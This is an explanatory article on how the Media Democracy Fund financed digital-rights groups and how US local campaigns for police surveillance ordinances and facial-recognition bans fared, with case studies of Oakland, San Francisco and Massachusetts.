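# The Media Democracy Fund and Campaigns Against Surveillance and Facial Recognition

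## What is the Media Democracy Fund, and how did it pay for work against surveillance?

The Media Democracy Fund (MDF) is an American fund that collects money from foundations, companies and individuals and grants it to groups working on digital rights, such as internet access, free expression online and privacy. Helen Brunner, who advised foundations on arts and free-speech funding, started it in 2006 and ran it from Washington, DC. Its best-known cause was net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. It also set up a fund for work against mass surveillance, and some of the groups MDF supported later campaigned for public control of police surveillance technology or for bans on facial recognition. The Democracy Fund, Pierre Omidyar's foundation, is a separate organization and one of MDF's donors.

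Brunner had advised the Albert A. List Foundation since 1996, the year Congress deregulated much of American telecommunications, and had persuaded its board to fund work on telecommunications policy. When the board decided to spend its remaining assets and close by 2004, she asked for a seed grant to attract other donors. She told Lentz (2016), in *Funding Net Neutrality Advocacy*, that List gave her $250,000, to be matched three to one. It took slightly over two years to raise the match from 11 funders. MDF began with a little over $1 million and made its first grants, totaling $625,000, in December 2006.

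InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, instead credits the seed grant to the Proteus Fund, another public charity. Brunner is the more reliable source, and the mix-up is easy to explain because Proteus evidently handled MDF's money in its early years. The Ford Foundation's November 2008 grant of $675,000, *For the Media Democracy Fund, a donors’ collaborative*, went to Proteus on MDF's behalf.

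In March 2018, a profile by the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA) put MDF's grants at over $25 million. MDF's own figure for July 2020, reproduced in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Media Democracy Fund* entry, was more than $34 million to over 200 organizations. By September 2025, the Media Democracy Fund website gave a total of more than $50 million in "investments". That total may well include payments to contractors, since Brunner had used the same word for a mixture of grants and contracts.

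### How a dollar reaches a campaign group

MDF is a pooled fund, in which several donors contribute money and one staff distributes it under a single strategy. This suits foundations that want to support digital rights but have no specialist to choose the groups. It also suits small groups that a large foundation would be unlikely to find.

Legally, MDF is a project of the New Venture Fund, a public charity in Washington. As MDF's fiscal sponsor, the charity houses the project, receives its money and files the tax returns. When the Ford Foundation awards a grant to MDF, Ford's database lists the New Venture Fund as the grantee and mentions MDF only in the description of the grant's purpose. The New Venture Fund holds the money for MDF, whose staff choose a recipient, and then pays that recipient as the legal grantor. The New Venture Fund also houses many projects with no connection to MDF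 (the Hewlett Foundation has paid it for campaigns on tax administration and reproductive rights), so a payment from it to a privacy group does not by itself show that MDF chose the group.

InfluenceWatch calls this structure "dark money" because it lets donors stay anonymous. The label is partly fair, since American charities do not have to name their donors publicly, but some of MDF's donors are known. Ford and Hewlett publish their grants, and CIMA's 2018 profile names eleven institutional donors, including the Open Society Foundations, the Wallace Global Fund, Tumblr and Microsoft. But in the letter announcing her departure, executive director Amber French counts more than 40 funding partners over her ten years at MDF (French 2024). An outsider can identify a fair number of them but can seldom tell how much each one gave, or for what.

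Some donors restricted how MDF could use their money. The Hewlett Foundation's *New Venture Fund* grant of May 2014 provided $400,000 for MDF's work on the open internet and access to communications, and Hewlett gave another $200,000 in July 2016 for work focused on net neutrality. Neither grant was meant for a campaign against police cameras. The Ford Foundation mostly gave core support, which MDF could spend across its programmes, including surveillance. Ford's largest known award to MDF, *Core support for the Media Democracy Fund to increase philanthropic investment* of March 2015, was $2.25 million for a single year.

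MDF typically awarded most of its money in a batch of grants each summer, which its staff called the docket. The grants could pay for a group's general operations or for a named project. According to CIMA, a grant usually began with a request from an MDF staff member, and the fund turned away unsolicited proposals, though an interested organization could fill in a short form on the website and hope for a reply. This gave MDF unusual control over who entered the field. It also means there are no public calls for proposals to show what the fund was looking for in a given year.

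The Rapid Response Fund was for work that could not wait until summer. Brunner said that it usually paid out within two weeks and could do so in 24 to 48 hours. Applicants had to show a unique and timely project. Groups that had merely run short of cash did not qualify, and neither did ongoing work that belonged in the annual round. The fund's speed seems useful for local campaigns, since a council may schedule a vote at short notice.

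Asking councillors to pass a surveillance ordinance is lobbying, which US tax law limits for 501(c)(3) charities such as the New Venture Fund. MDF's grantees could do some lobbying within those limits, and Brunner created the Media Democracy Action Fund to support more. The Action Fund has a different legal parent, the 1630 Fund, which is a 501(c)(4) organization and can lobby much more freely. MDF states that its private foundation partners take no part in the Action Fund's grantmaking and that it does not consult them about lobbying. Ford's money therefore cannot pay for the Action Fund's grants, and the Action Fund has to raise money elsewhere.

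In June 2017 MDF received $1.91 million through the Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Media Democracy Fund to increase investment*, which ran for about a year. A few months later, CIMA reported that MDF's average grant was around $30,000. At that size, the Ford money could have funded at most about 64 grants, and core support also has to cover salaries, consultants, meetings and any fiscal sponsor fees. Inside Philanthropy's later profile, *Media Democracy Fund*, estimates the average grant at about $20,000, which would raise the maximum to about 95, but it also says the scope of MDF's grantmaking is hard to ascertain. Project grants occasionally exceeded $100,000, but a $30,000 grant would not pay a full-time organizer for a year in most American cities.

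Repeat grants made up some of the difference. If MDF had given $34 million to 200 organizations by 2020, the average recipient had received roughly $170,000, or five to six grants of the usual size. MDF was probably a small but steady donor to most grantees, and an early one to some.

### The Surveillance Fund

In 2013, the year of Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency (NSA), MDF created a Surveillance Fund. Brunner described its purpose as a coordinated response to mass surveillance by the NSA and US law enforcement. The fund's remit therefore included police departments, though she did not mention facial recognition.

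This was one of several issue funds that MDF ran beside the annual docket. The others covered copyright, the open internet and work abroad, and all of them could make grants throughout the year. Brunner said openly that MDF gave its net neutrality fund its own name because donors who cared about that one fight would give to a fund labeled for it. Her account of that campaign is the best available guide to how an issue fund operated. MDF's staff first worked out which groups could already do the work, which could do it very well with another $50,000, and which had no capacity but would bring in a constituency that nobody else reached. They then funded a set of connected efforts (legal work, online mobilization, civil rights organizing and business outreach), kept a communications firm on retainer and held a weekly meeting to keep the people working on each effort informed about the others.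 MDF put about $5 million into the campaign from January 2014 until the time of the interview.

No comparable public record seems to exist for the Surveillance Fund. Neither Brunner nor CIMA gave a figure for it, and no donor is on record as having given to it specifically. Even its rough size is therefore unknown, as is whether it drew mainly on Ford's core support or on earmarked gifts. Brunner's phrase about a coordinated response suggests that MDF ran it like the net neutrality campaign, but this is a guess.

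The fund's dates are slightly better documented. It was on MDF's website by March 2015, and CIMA still listed it among the active issue funds in March 2018, but the available record ends there. InfluenceWatch reported in about 2020 that MDF's work against internet surveillance had expanded, but the supporting detail comes from CIMA's profile, in which an MDF staff member was talking about digital security. That means helping activist groups protect their own accounts and devices against attack, which is useful to people under surveillance but quite different from campaigning to stop a police department from buying cameras.

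The gap after 2018 is awkward because the fight over facial recognition was only then becoming national. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces, either to confirm who someone is, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, or to find out who someone is, as when police run a picture of a stranger against a database of photographs. Its opponents have asked for bans, which forbid a use indefinitely, and moratoriums, which forbid a use for a set time or until rules are in place. In July 2019, the digital rights group Fight for the Future demanded a federal ban on all government use, in a press release that survives as Common Dreams' *Fight for the Future Launches Major New Campaign* (2019). That ban would still have let private companies scan faces. Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology recommended a moratorium on face surveillance so that communities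 could work out how to use it fairly, "if at all", according to a summary by the MacArthur Foundation, which funds the center.

Fight for the Future made its demand sixteen months after the last dated listing of the Surveillance Fund. There is no evidence of whether the fund was still making grants by then.

### What MDF turned to instead

MDF's focus was shifting by 2017, when, according to French's letter, it began work on "digital threats to democracy", which covered false information online and the power of the large platforms. In 2018 MDF also began managing the NetGain Partnership, a group of large foundations that coordinate their spending on technology. The Disinfo Defense League followed in 2020. It is a network of community organizations that counters disinformation aimed at communities of color, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave money specifically for it. In 2022 MDF launched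 a programme to help state coalitions use new federal broadband money.

The Ford Foundation's descriptions of its grants show the same drift. *Core support for the Media Democracy Fund*, a $1.225 million grant from March 2014, was meant to build capacity in media policy. The $1.615 million approved in August 2018 was for the "internet rights field", a description broad enough to include privacy work. The March 2020 grant of $1,650,500 was for an "open, secure, and equitable internet", according to the Ford Foundation entry. Managing NetGain was added to the description for a $1,335,500 grant in April 2021 and was included again for the $1.8 million approved a year later. By March 2023, a separate $300,000 grant was solely for managing NetGain.

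MDF once advertised a response to mass surveillance by the NSA and the police, but its website listed no surveillance programme in September 2025. The site listed broadband access, the accountability of technology companies, the Disinfo Defense League, NetGain, a scheme that places technologists in advocacy groups, and the Unicorn Fund, which gives awards to grassroots leaders who come under attack for speaking out. A grant for a campaign against facial recognition could still fit under accountability, which MDF defines broadly.

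### Whether MDF still operates

This is unclear. In April 2024 French announced that she would leave in May, writing that MDF had "never been stronger" and had secured more than $9 million the year before. That month the Ford Foundation approved a tie-off grant, the final grant a funder makes as it ends its support. The grant, titled *Tie-off core support for the Media Democracy Fund*, was for $350,000 and ran from March 2024 to March 2026.

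A tie-off shows that one donor was leaving, but it isn't evidence that MDF was closing. Ford's database lists at least ten grants for MDF between 2008 and 2024, worth about $13.1 million in total. That made Ford a very large donor over the long run, but it mattered less toward the end. The only new Ford grant on record for 2023 is the $300,000 for NetGain, while MDF says it secured $9 million that year, so judging by those figures MDF could have survived the loss. But MDF has no endowment and must raise its budget each year, and in September 2025 its website still listed interim staff as executive director, chief of staff and grants manager, well over a year after French had left.

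There is no known notice that MDF has closed, and no known dated evidence that it has made grants since then. As of May 2026, the NetGain Partnership's website did not name MDF or anyone else as the partnership's manager, but its text refers to the nine years since 2015 and so probably dates from 2024. The Disinfo Defense League, which MDF started, is still active. On May 28, 2026, the league and the advocacy group Free Press launched a campaign against corporate and government spying. Among other things, the campaign aims to stop data brokers from selling personal information to law enforcement and to help people use open-records requests to expose local surveillance deals. The announcement, Free Press' *Dozens of Civil-Rights and Civil-Liberties Groups Launch 'Solidarity Over Surveillance'* (2026), names more than twenty partner organizations, including Fight for the Future but not MDF.

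## Which groups fighting surveillance did it fund, and what do the records prove?

MDF supported at least seven groups that campaigned against surveillance, but no known record shows that it gave any of them a grant specifically for that work. There is also no known MDF grant specifically for a surveillance ordinance or a ban on facial recognition.

Records show that MDF gave grants to all seven groups, but not that any of the grants were for surveillance work. Their purposes were general, unknown or something else, such as net neutrality. No known source names the national American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which leads the campaign for surveillance ordinances, as an MDF grantee, but MDF did support its Massachusetts affiliate.

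### The seven groups

Most of the evidence comes from three sources. Brunner named some early grantees in her interview with Lentz. Media Democracy Fund's *Public Interest Technology Fellowships* lists organizations that either received part of the cost of employing a technologist or hosted a visiting doctoral student. InfluenceWatch names some of the grantees that MDF listed on its website in 2020. None of them gives an amount for any of the seven groups.

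| Group | Link to MDF | Known purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Media Justice (now MediaJustice) | Early network grants; net neutrality fund, 2014; technologist, 2017–18 | Network building; net neutrality | Lentz; Media Democracy Fund |
| Media Alliance | First network grant, undated | Network building | Lentz |
| Fight for the Future | Net neutrality fund, 2014; technologists, 2015–16 and 2017–18 | Net neutrality | Lentz; Media Democracy Fund |
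| Demand Progress | Net neutrality fund, 2014; technologists, 2015–18; on the 2020 list | Net neutrality | Lentz; Media Democracy Fund; InfluenceWatch |
| ACLU of Massachusetts | Technologist, 2016–17; on the 2020 list | Unknown | Media Democracy Fund; InfluenceWatch |
| Brennan Center for Justice | On the 2020 list; visiting student, 2020 | Unknown | InfluenceWatch; Media Democracy Fund |
| Free Press | Net neutrality fund, 2014; visiting student, 2017; on the 2020 list | Net neutrality | Lentz; Media Democracy Fund; InfluenceWatch |

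The oldest links are in Oakland, California. Brunner worked there with Malkia Cyril of the Youth Media Council and Jeff Perlstein of Media Alliance to design the Media Action Grassroots Network (MAG-Net), a national network of local organizing groups working on media and telecommunications policy. Media Alliance offered to be the network's fiscal sponsor and received the first grant. Coordination then moved to the Youth Media Council, which became the Center for Media Justice in 2008 and MediaJustice in 2019. MDF therefore probably made the first grant between December 2006, when it began making grants, and 2008.

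Media Alliance's *Our Supporters* lists a "Proteus Foundation" among its institutional funders, but not MDF. Proteus handled MDF's money in the early years, so the entry may refer to the MAG-Net grant under the name of the charity that paid it, or to an unrelated gift. Either way, the grant Brunner described was for building a network, and it came years before Oakland's fight over surveillance rules.

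The Center for Media Justice had a much longer relationship with MDF. The organizer amalia deloney ran MAG-Net there before joining MDF as a senior program officer, so MDF's staff must have known the group's work well. But Grantable's *The Center for Media Justice*, a compilation of tax filings, shows that the group's grant for a "surveillance program" came from Warsh-Mott Legacy, not MDF. It was for $30,000 in 2024. Ford gave $700,000 in general and core support the same year, some of which could also have paid for surveillance work.

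Four of the seven were among the ten initial grantees of MDF's net neutrality fund. MDF was running its Surveillance Fund at the same time, but Brunner did not name any of that fund's grantees. A list of them would largely show which groups MDF funded to fight surveillance.

### What the technologists worked on

The technologist grants are harder to classify. Starting in 2015, Ford and MDF jointly offered matching money to organizations that created a full-time technologist post for at least 12 months. The technologist and the host's supervisor chose the projects, so a technologist at Fight for the Future or the ACLU of Massachusetts could easily have worked on surveillance. MDF gives only three examples of projects. In one, a technologist advocated for US broadband privacy by attending congressional meetings, doing policy research and making explanatory videos. This is the closest example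 on record of MDF funding a campaign against surveillance, in this case by companies. But MDF doesn't name the host or the year. The host could have been Demand Progress or one of several other Washington groups.

Most technologists started in December or January, so the one who joined Fight for the Future in the 2017–18 round would have finished a 12-month term around the end of 2018, some months before the group demanded a federal ban on facial recognition in July 2019. The post at the ACLU of Massachusetts would have ended a year earlier, but the group seems to have found money to continue it. In April 2019, the Ford Foundation gave the Massachusetts group $30,000 directly through a grant titled *For the ongoing work of a technology fellow*, which doesn't mention MDF.

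That group also had far larger backers for its technology work. In March 2013, the ACLU (2013) announced that two local industry leaders, Joshua Boger and Paul Sagan, were giving $1 million to the Massachusetts affiliate's new technology and civil liberties initiative and offering up to $1 million more in matching funds. MDF's contribution, whatever its amount, came more than three years later.

The timing fits better for Georgetown's Center on Privacy and Technology, which recommended a moratorium on face surveillance. It hosted an MDF-supported technologist in the 2018–19 round, who would have worked there through most of 2019 if the round followed the usual schedule. The technologist's work there is unknown.

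The student fellowships are weaker evidence of MDF funding, because hosting a student is not the same as receiving a grant. MDF matched doctoral students from the University of Florida with advocacy groups for the summer, and the Open Society Foundations paid for the pilot. The only sign that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, received an actual grant is its name on the 2020 list.

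### Why tax filings do not settle the matter

The annual tax return of the New Venture Fund, MDF's fiscal sponsor, lists the grants of all the sponsor's projects together without identifying which project each payment came from, so the return alone does not establish the missing amounts.

The New Venture Fund's 2014 return, republished by the nonprofit data site Siviq, reveals little about what its grants were for. The fund reported $195,000 for the Center for Media Justice, $90,000 for Free Press and $75,000 for Free Press's lobbying affiliate, all under "Other - Journalism", and $25,000 for the Brennan Center under "Other - Poverty Research". It listed another $80,000 for Center for Rights Inc in Boston, apparently Fight for the Future's charitable arm, under nonpartisan civic participation. None of these headings mentions surveillance or privacy.

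The headings are also unreliable, so a surveillance grant could be filed under any of them. MDF's staff told CIMA that the fund did not support media directly, so "journalism" is an odd description of its grants. Inside Philanthropy describes MDF's support for the Center for Rural Strategies as help for rural groups working on media and technology policy, but the sponsor filed its $85,000 payment to the center under environmental programs. The sponsor also classified Public Knowledge, a Washington advocacy group, as a local government body and filed $125,000 for it under global development and health. Both groups were initial grantees of MDF's net neutrality fund.

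The amounts don't identify the project either. The Center for Media Justice received $195,000, more than six times the average MDF grant that CIMA later reported. The payment could combine several MDF grants, including money for MAG-Net's regional members, or include money from other New Venture Fund projects.

A payment from the New Venture Fund to Demand Progress does not necessarily show that MDF chose to fund the group. In June 2016 the Ford Foundation approved a single grant of $2,015,000 to the New Venture Fund, which covered core support for both MDF and Demand Progress's advocacy on civil liberties and internet freedom. Ford's entry does not list separate amounts for the two. A later payment from the New Venture Fund to Demand Progress could therefore be Ford's money passing through the sponsor, with no decision by MDF. In July 2018 Ford approved more core support for the Demand Progress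 Education Fund, the group's charitable arm. That support was eventually worth $475,000, according to the Ford Foundation. By August 2022 Ford listed the education fund itself as the grantee, so the uncertainty mainly affects earlier years.

A group may also be missing from a return even though MDF funded it. Demand Progress is not named among the recipients on the 2014 return, although it was one of the first grantees of the net neutrality fund that MDF created that year. The New Venture Fund may already have housed some of Demand Progress's work, in which case an MDF grant would have been a transfer between two accounts inside one charity and would not appear in a list of grants to outside organizations. Or MDF may have paid in a different year or through the Action Fund.

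Newer returns are even harder to use because the sponsor has grown so much. The New Venture Fund reported $459.9 million in grants for 2024, including $211.9 million under a single heading for civil rights, social action and advocacy. MDF said it had secured more than $9 million in 2023. If it had granted all of that in 2024, the money would have been about 4% of the total under that heading. A grant agreement, or a grantee's accounts showing a restricted gift from MDF, would be much better evidence than the sponsor's return.

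### The criticism that MDF hides its donors

In its "dark money" criticism, the Capital Research Center objects to anonymous donors and also argues, on InfluenceWatch, that Arabella Advisors, a for-profit consultancy, manages the New Venture Fund as part of a wider network.

The New Venture Fund, MDF's sponsor, reported in its own filing that it paid Arabella about $8.3 million in 2014 for management, staff and consulting. It also reported that Eric Kessler, the fund's president, owned more than 35% of Arabella (Siviq reproduces the disclosure). Kessler therefore had a large financial interest in the fund's main contractor, but this does not show that Arabella chose MDF's grantees.

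MDF named many of its funders, and its sponsor files public returns, which is how outsiders know about the payments to Arabella. These disclosures count against the charge of secrecy. InfluenceWatch itself lists twelve foundations that MDF disclosed, including the Knight Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. Its examples of grantees also came from MDF's website.

That is a fair answer to the claim that everything is hidden. But the twelve names are fewer than a third of the funding partners French counted, and the list doesn't show whether a gift was for surveillance work.

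The critics identify no hidden donor behind a campaign against surveillance and offer no evidence that a donor steered one. These questions would matter most for broadband privacy, because the rules at issue covered internet providers but not websites, so an online company might have had a commercial reason to support them. Tumblr and Microsoft gave to MDF openly, but there is no evidence that either gave for that reason.

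### The campaign against NSA surveillance

The grantees' national work is much clearer than who paid for it. On October 26, 2013, a few months after Snowden's first leaks, StopWatching.Us, a coalition of more than 100 organizations and individuals, held a mass rally in Washington against NSA surveillance. Demand Progress, Fight for the Future, Free Press and the national ACLU helped organize it, according to Web We Want's *Rallying Against NSA Surveillance (1)*.

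Web We Want, an open-internet initiative that made small grants, recorded $1,000 for the rally. Its second entry, *Anti Surveillance Rally In Washington DC*, lists $1,000 toward a permit, banners and posters for Demand Progress's part in the event. The two entries may describe the same money. MDF created its Surveillance Fund that same year, and it would be a little surprising if none of the fund's money reached the rally's organizers. However, the only known grants for the event came from Web We Want, not MDF.

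Many of the same groups joined The Day We Fight Back, an online protest on February 11, 2014, in which websites displayed banners urging visitors to contact Congress. Until Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers involved and the time and length of each call. The act left those records with the phone companies and required the government to request them using a specific identifier, such as a phone number.

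This was a real restriction, but protesters including Demand Progress and Fight for the Future opposed the final bill as too weak and preferred to let the underlying powers expire. It is also hard to credit the protests with the result because Congress was under other pressures. A federal appeals court had ruled in May 2015 that the bulk programme went beyond what the law allowed, and the expiry of the relevant part of the Patriot Act on June 1 forced Congress to decide.

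The act did little to limit Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under that section, the government can collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. It also collects messages from Americans in contact with those targets, and the FBI can search the collected material for an American's name or email address. The Brennan Center and Demand Progress have both campaigned to require a warrant for such searches.

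They came very close in April 2024, when an amendment requiring a warrant failed in the House of Representatives in a 212–212 tie. Congress then renewed Section 702 without the requirement until April 20, 2026, which put the question back before lawmakers. The expiry date provides less leverage than it appears to, because the law's transition rules keep yearly approvals the surveillance court has already granted valid until they run out. Collection can therefore continue for months after the statute lapses.

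### The broadband privacy rules

In October 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules requiring internet providers to get a customer's permission before using or selling sensitive information such as browsing history. Fight for the Future supported the rules. According to InfluenceWatch's profile of the group, the providers objected that the rules would put them at a disadvantage to Google and Facebook, which had a different regulator with looser requirements.

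The providers won when Congress voted to repeal the rules in March 2017, before the main consent requirements had taken effect. President Trump signed the repeal in April. Fight for the Future then raised money from the public for billboards attacking four members of Congress who had voted for the repeal: Representatives Marsha Blackburn and John Rutherford, and Senators Jeff Flake and Dean Heller. The billboards listed how much money each member had received from the telecommunications industry.

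Congress had already used the Congressional Review Act to repeal the consent requirements. The act bars an agency from reissuing a rule in substantially the same form unless a new law authorizes it, so the FCC could not simply restore the requirements under a later administration.

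## How did campaigns for community control over police surveillance fare?

City councils were easier to persuade than Congress. By November 2026, 26 American jurisdictions had adopted some form of surveillance ordinance, a local law that requires public notice and usually a vote by elected officials before police acquire or use a surveillance tool. These laws showed the public a lot of the technology police had and led to a few bans. But they seldom took away a tool police already had, and large networks of license plate readers spread in Oakland and San Francisco despite their ordinances.

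### How a surveillance ordinance works

Most of these laws borrow from an ACLU model bill. Vincent Southerland, a law professor at New York University, examines the bill in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, a draft he published as *The Master's Tools and a Mission* (2023).

A police department that wants drones, for example, first publishes an impact report and a use policy. The report explains how the drones work, how they could affect civil rights and how the department would limit the harm. The policy sets binding rules on when officers may fly them, how long the department keeps the footage and who else may see it. In some cities an advisory board reviews both documents before the council does. The council then holds a hearing and votes. Under the model bill, it may approve the drones only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the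 costs, that civil liberties are safe and that no group will bear a disparate impact.

After approval, the department reports every year on how it used the tool, and the council can change the rules or end its use. Oakland asks for detailed reports. A police report on the crime lab's DNA equipment, included in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026), lists 414 requests completed in 2025, 43 cases in which the lab passed files to the district attorney, no complaints, and the price of individual machines.

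The model bill requires the same steps for tools police already use. Police must stop using any tool the council has not approved within 180 days of receiving the paperwork. Residents can sue over violations, which are also crimes.

Actual ordinances are often weaker than the model. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a survey by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, found that almost all of them require a vote and most require an impact report and use policies, but only "several" have a means of enforcement. The model has gaps too. A new version of an approved tool needs no new vote unless its capabilities differ significantly, which leaves room for argument when a vendor adds features through software updates.

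### The spread of the laws

Santa Clara County in California passed the first such ordinance in June 2016. That September the ACLU began Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), a campaign for similar laws elsewhere, with 17 other national organizations, according to Common Dreams (2020). Donald Trump's election two months later made the campaign more urgent, because organizers feared that federal agencies would use local police data to find immigrants. At least 19 cities had introduced bills by June 2017, according to *In the Face of Trump's Surveillance Threats, Local Movements Demand Disclosure* (Bernd, 2017). The proposal in Pensacola, Florida, had supporters in both parties.

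Dayton and Detroit adopted the 20th and 21st community control laws in 2021. The ACLU's Chad Marlow calculated then that a new one had passed every 2.67 months. Adoption has since slowed to only five more jurisdictions in over five years. The latest count, in the ACLU of Georgia's *Protect our Privacy*, updated on November 4, 2026, is 26 jurisdictions with nearly 18 million residents.

The population figure also makes the laws look stronger than they are. New York City, with around 8.5 million people, accounts for nearly half of it. Its 2020 law requires police to disclose their surveillance tools but doesn't give the city council a vote on them.

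### What happened after the laws passed

Southerland studied Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco, which he chose because each had a separate advisory body to review police requests. He relied on public records, press reports and interviews, including interviews with two members of Seattle's advisory group. Since he did not compare these cities with others that had no ordinance, he can show what happened under the laws but not how much difference the laws made. His evidence stops in early 2022.

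The clearest benefit he found was disclosure. Seattle's review revealed a transportation department system that tracked phones and cars through their WiFi signals, which even a member of the advisory group had not known about. DeGroff and Cahn (2021), in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, likewise thought early compliance was telling the public more about tools that many residents did not know existed.

But disclosure depended on police cooperation. Seattle had passed an earlier ordinance in 2013, but its police still secretly acquired software for monitoring social media. San Francisco's police listed 44 surveillance technologies, and more than two years after the city passed its law, only two had an approved policy. The department could keep using the other 42 in the meantime, so it had little reason to hurry.

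By September 2021, Seattle's council had approved eight police technologies and rejected none. The advisory group had asked the city to keep license plate data for 45 days instead of 90, but the council stayed with 90. The policy document for patrol-car plate readers alone was 353 pages long, and unpaid volunteers had to check it. An average of nine members of the public commented on each technology, and the city's review found that most commenters were not from the communities most likely to be under surveillance.

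Berkeley's police review commission approved all four tools that came before it. Its successor, the Police Accountability Board, has been tougher. In a March 2026 letter, the board warned that a proposal for fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones would put all of the department's active surveillance on one company's platform, Flock Safety's (Berkeley PAB, 2026). It had received the governing contract only eight days earlier. Berkeley already had 52 Flock license plate readers. The city had temporarily withdrawn the expansion after public opposition, but police kept asking for it, according to City of Berkeley's *Social Justice Implications of contracts with the Immigration Data Broker, Flock Safety* (2026).

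### Oakland

Oakland's ordinance grew out of a fight over the Domain Awareness Center, a $10.9 million surveillance hub. The center began with a federal grant to protect the port, but by 2013 the city planned to connect more than 700 cameras across Oakland with plate readers and gunshot detectors, and later to add facial recognition. Internal messages suggested that staff were more interested in watching protests than in solving violent crime. The plan became public around the time of Snowden's leaks, when residents were still angry about the violent police response to the 2011 Occupy protests.

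Residents formed the group now called Oakland Privacy and spent months lobbying the council. In March 2014 the council confined the center to the port and airport, barred it from using facial recognition and license plate readers, and set up a citizens' committee to write a privacy policy. That committee led to a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission of volunteers, which the council approved about two years later.

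The commission adapted the ACLU's model bill and proposed an ordinance in January 2017. Its chair, Brian Hofer, told Bernd that he expected the police union to fight the penalties, which included a misdemeanor charge. The council passed the ordinance in spring 2018 without making violations a crime, but it is unclear whether the union was responsible.

Of MDF's two Oakland grantees, Media Alliance is more closely connected to the Oakland campaign. Its director, Tracy Rosenberg, has also been a prominent advocate for Oakland Privacy, which Southerland describes as having the leading role. The other grantee, the Center for Media Justice, has no comparable documented role in the campaign.

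The commission won some restrictions. While reviewing a crime analysis tool, it discovered a function for predicting crime, and in January 2021 the council banned predictive policing and biometric surveillance. The commission's opposition also helped stop a $75,000 grant for private cameras in Chinatown, and the city spent the money on street lighting.

Plate readers photograph passing cars and store each plate with the time and place. In February 2021 the commission recommended a two-year halt to their use because police had not carried out the required audits, documented data-sharing requests or given the council annual reports. It later found that most searches took place within 48 hours of a photograph, though police kept the data for two years, and that the readers had been instrumental in solving only one crime. Hofer sued the city that September for failing to follow its own ordinance,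 but police went on using the cameras.

In 2025 Oakland police asked for a $2.25 million contract with Flock to keep and expand a network of nearly 300 cameras. The commission voted 4–2 against it in October, citing the risk that Flock would share data, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). In November a council committee deadlocked 2–2 after more than 100 people signed up to speak, most of them opposed, as Oakland North reported in *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). The full council approved the contract 7–1 in December.

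Eight months later, Oakland still had not signed the Flock contract. In Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter who had checked with the police speculated that the cameras were running under an agreement with the state highway patrol. The interview also cites the police department's annual report for 2025, which lists about 638 million plate captures, or roughly 1.7 million a day.

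The commission backed that report 5–0 in June 2026, finding that the benefits outweighed the costs. This is less of a reversal than it seems, since the October vote was about expansion and the June vote about the previous year's use. But the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's minutes show that reports now pass easily. In April and June it endorsed all ten reports it considered, with only one dissenting vote. The minutes record no discussion of four of them, including the report on police drones. In July the commission took up allegations that two intelligence-sharing networks had accessed Oakland's Flock data in violation of state law.

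### San Francisco's ordinance and its retreat

San Francisco passed its ordinance, which included the country's first municipal ban on facial recognition, in May 2019. More than two dozen organizations supported it, and Southerland's list of them includes three documented MDF grantees: the Center for Media Justice, Media Alliance and Fight for the Future. There is no evidence that MDF paid for their part in the campaign.

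In March 2024 the city's voters loosened the law by approving Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. Police may now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it, so public review can come after the tool is in use. The measure also lets police deploy drones and public cameras without the board's advance approval.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors had already unanimously approved a policy for license plate readers in 2021, under the stricter rules, so the city did not need this change to use them. In 2024 the city announced a network of about 400 Flock cameras.

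By September 2026, an investigation by the city's Human Rights Commission had found gaps in the oversight of that network. Maxwell (2026) reported in *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation* that Mayor Daniel Lurie announced new safeguards, but the city adopted only some of the commission's recommendations. Sturm (2026) reported in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* that similar existing rules had failed to prevent questionable searches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted the city to give up the cameras. Writing on its behalf in *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards*, Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid (2026) argued that the cameras endanger residents. The contract comes up for renewal in February 2027.

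### Cambridge, Somerville and Boston

Cambridge adopted a community control ordinance in December 2018, Somerville in 2019 and Boston in 2021. Cambridge police need the city council's approval before they buy or use various surveillance tools and must report regularly on their use, according to HKS Spotlight's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)*. Boston's law also restricts the student information that schools may pass to police. Somerville and Boston separately banned government use of facial recognition.

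The ACLU of Massachusetts campaigned for these laws. The national ACLU supplied the model bill, and its state affiliates worked with local groups to adapt it. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)* still offers talking points to residents who want an ordinance in their town. The technologist MDF helped fund at the Massachusetts affiliate had probably finished a first term about a year before Cambridge acted.

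In August 2026 the affiliate published a toolkit for residents who want their towns to stop using Flock. The affiliate mainly objects that police elsewhere can search Massachusetts drivers' data through the company's national network. A city can refuse to share its own data, but its ordinance doesn't apply to cameras in the next town.

### Two opposite objections

Some opponents of police surveillance think these laws make it worse. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group that wants to abolish police surveillance, argues that an ordinance gives police a checklist and that completing it makes a surveillance tool look legitimate. Southerland, who also wants abolition, cites wiretapping as a precedent. Congress strictly limited it in 1968, but over the following decades wiretaps increased and lawmakers added to the list of crimes that could justify one.

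San Francisco police keep Flock photographs longer than other Bay Area departments do, and they say a 2023 ordinance leaves them no choice, as Solinsky Duryea (2026) reported in *Mayor’s ‘strong’ policies leave police with Flock photos longer*. The supervisors who approved the ordinance could change it, but until they do, police can cite the oversight process as their reason for keeping the data.

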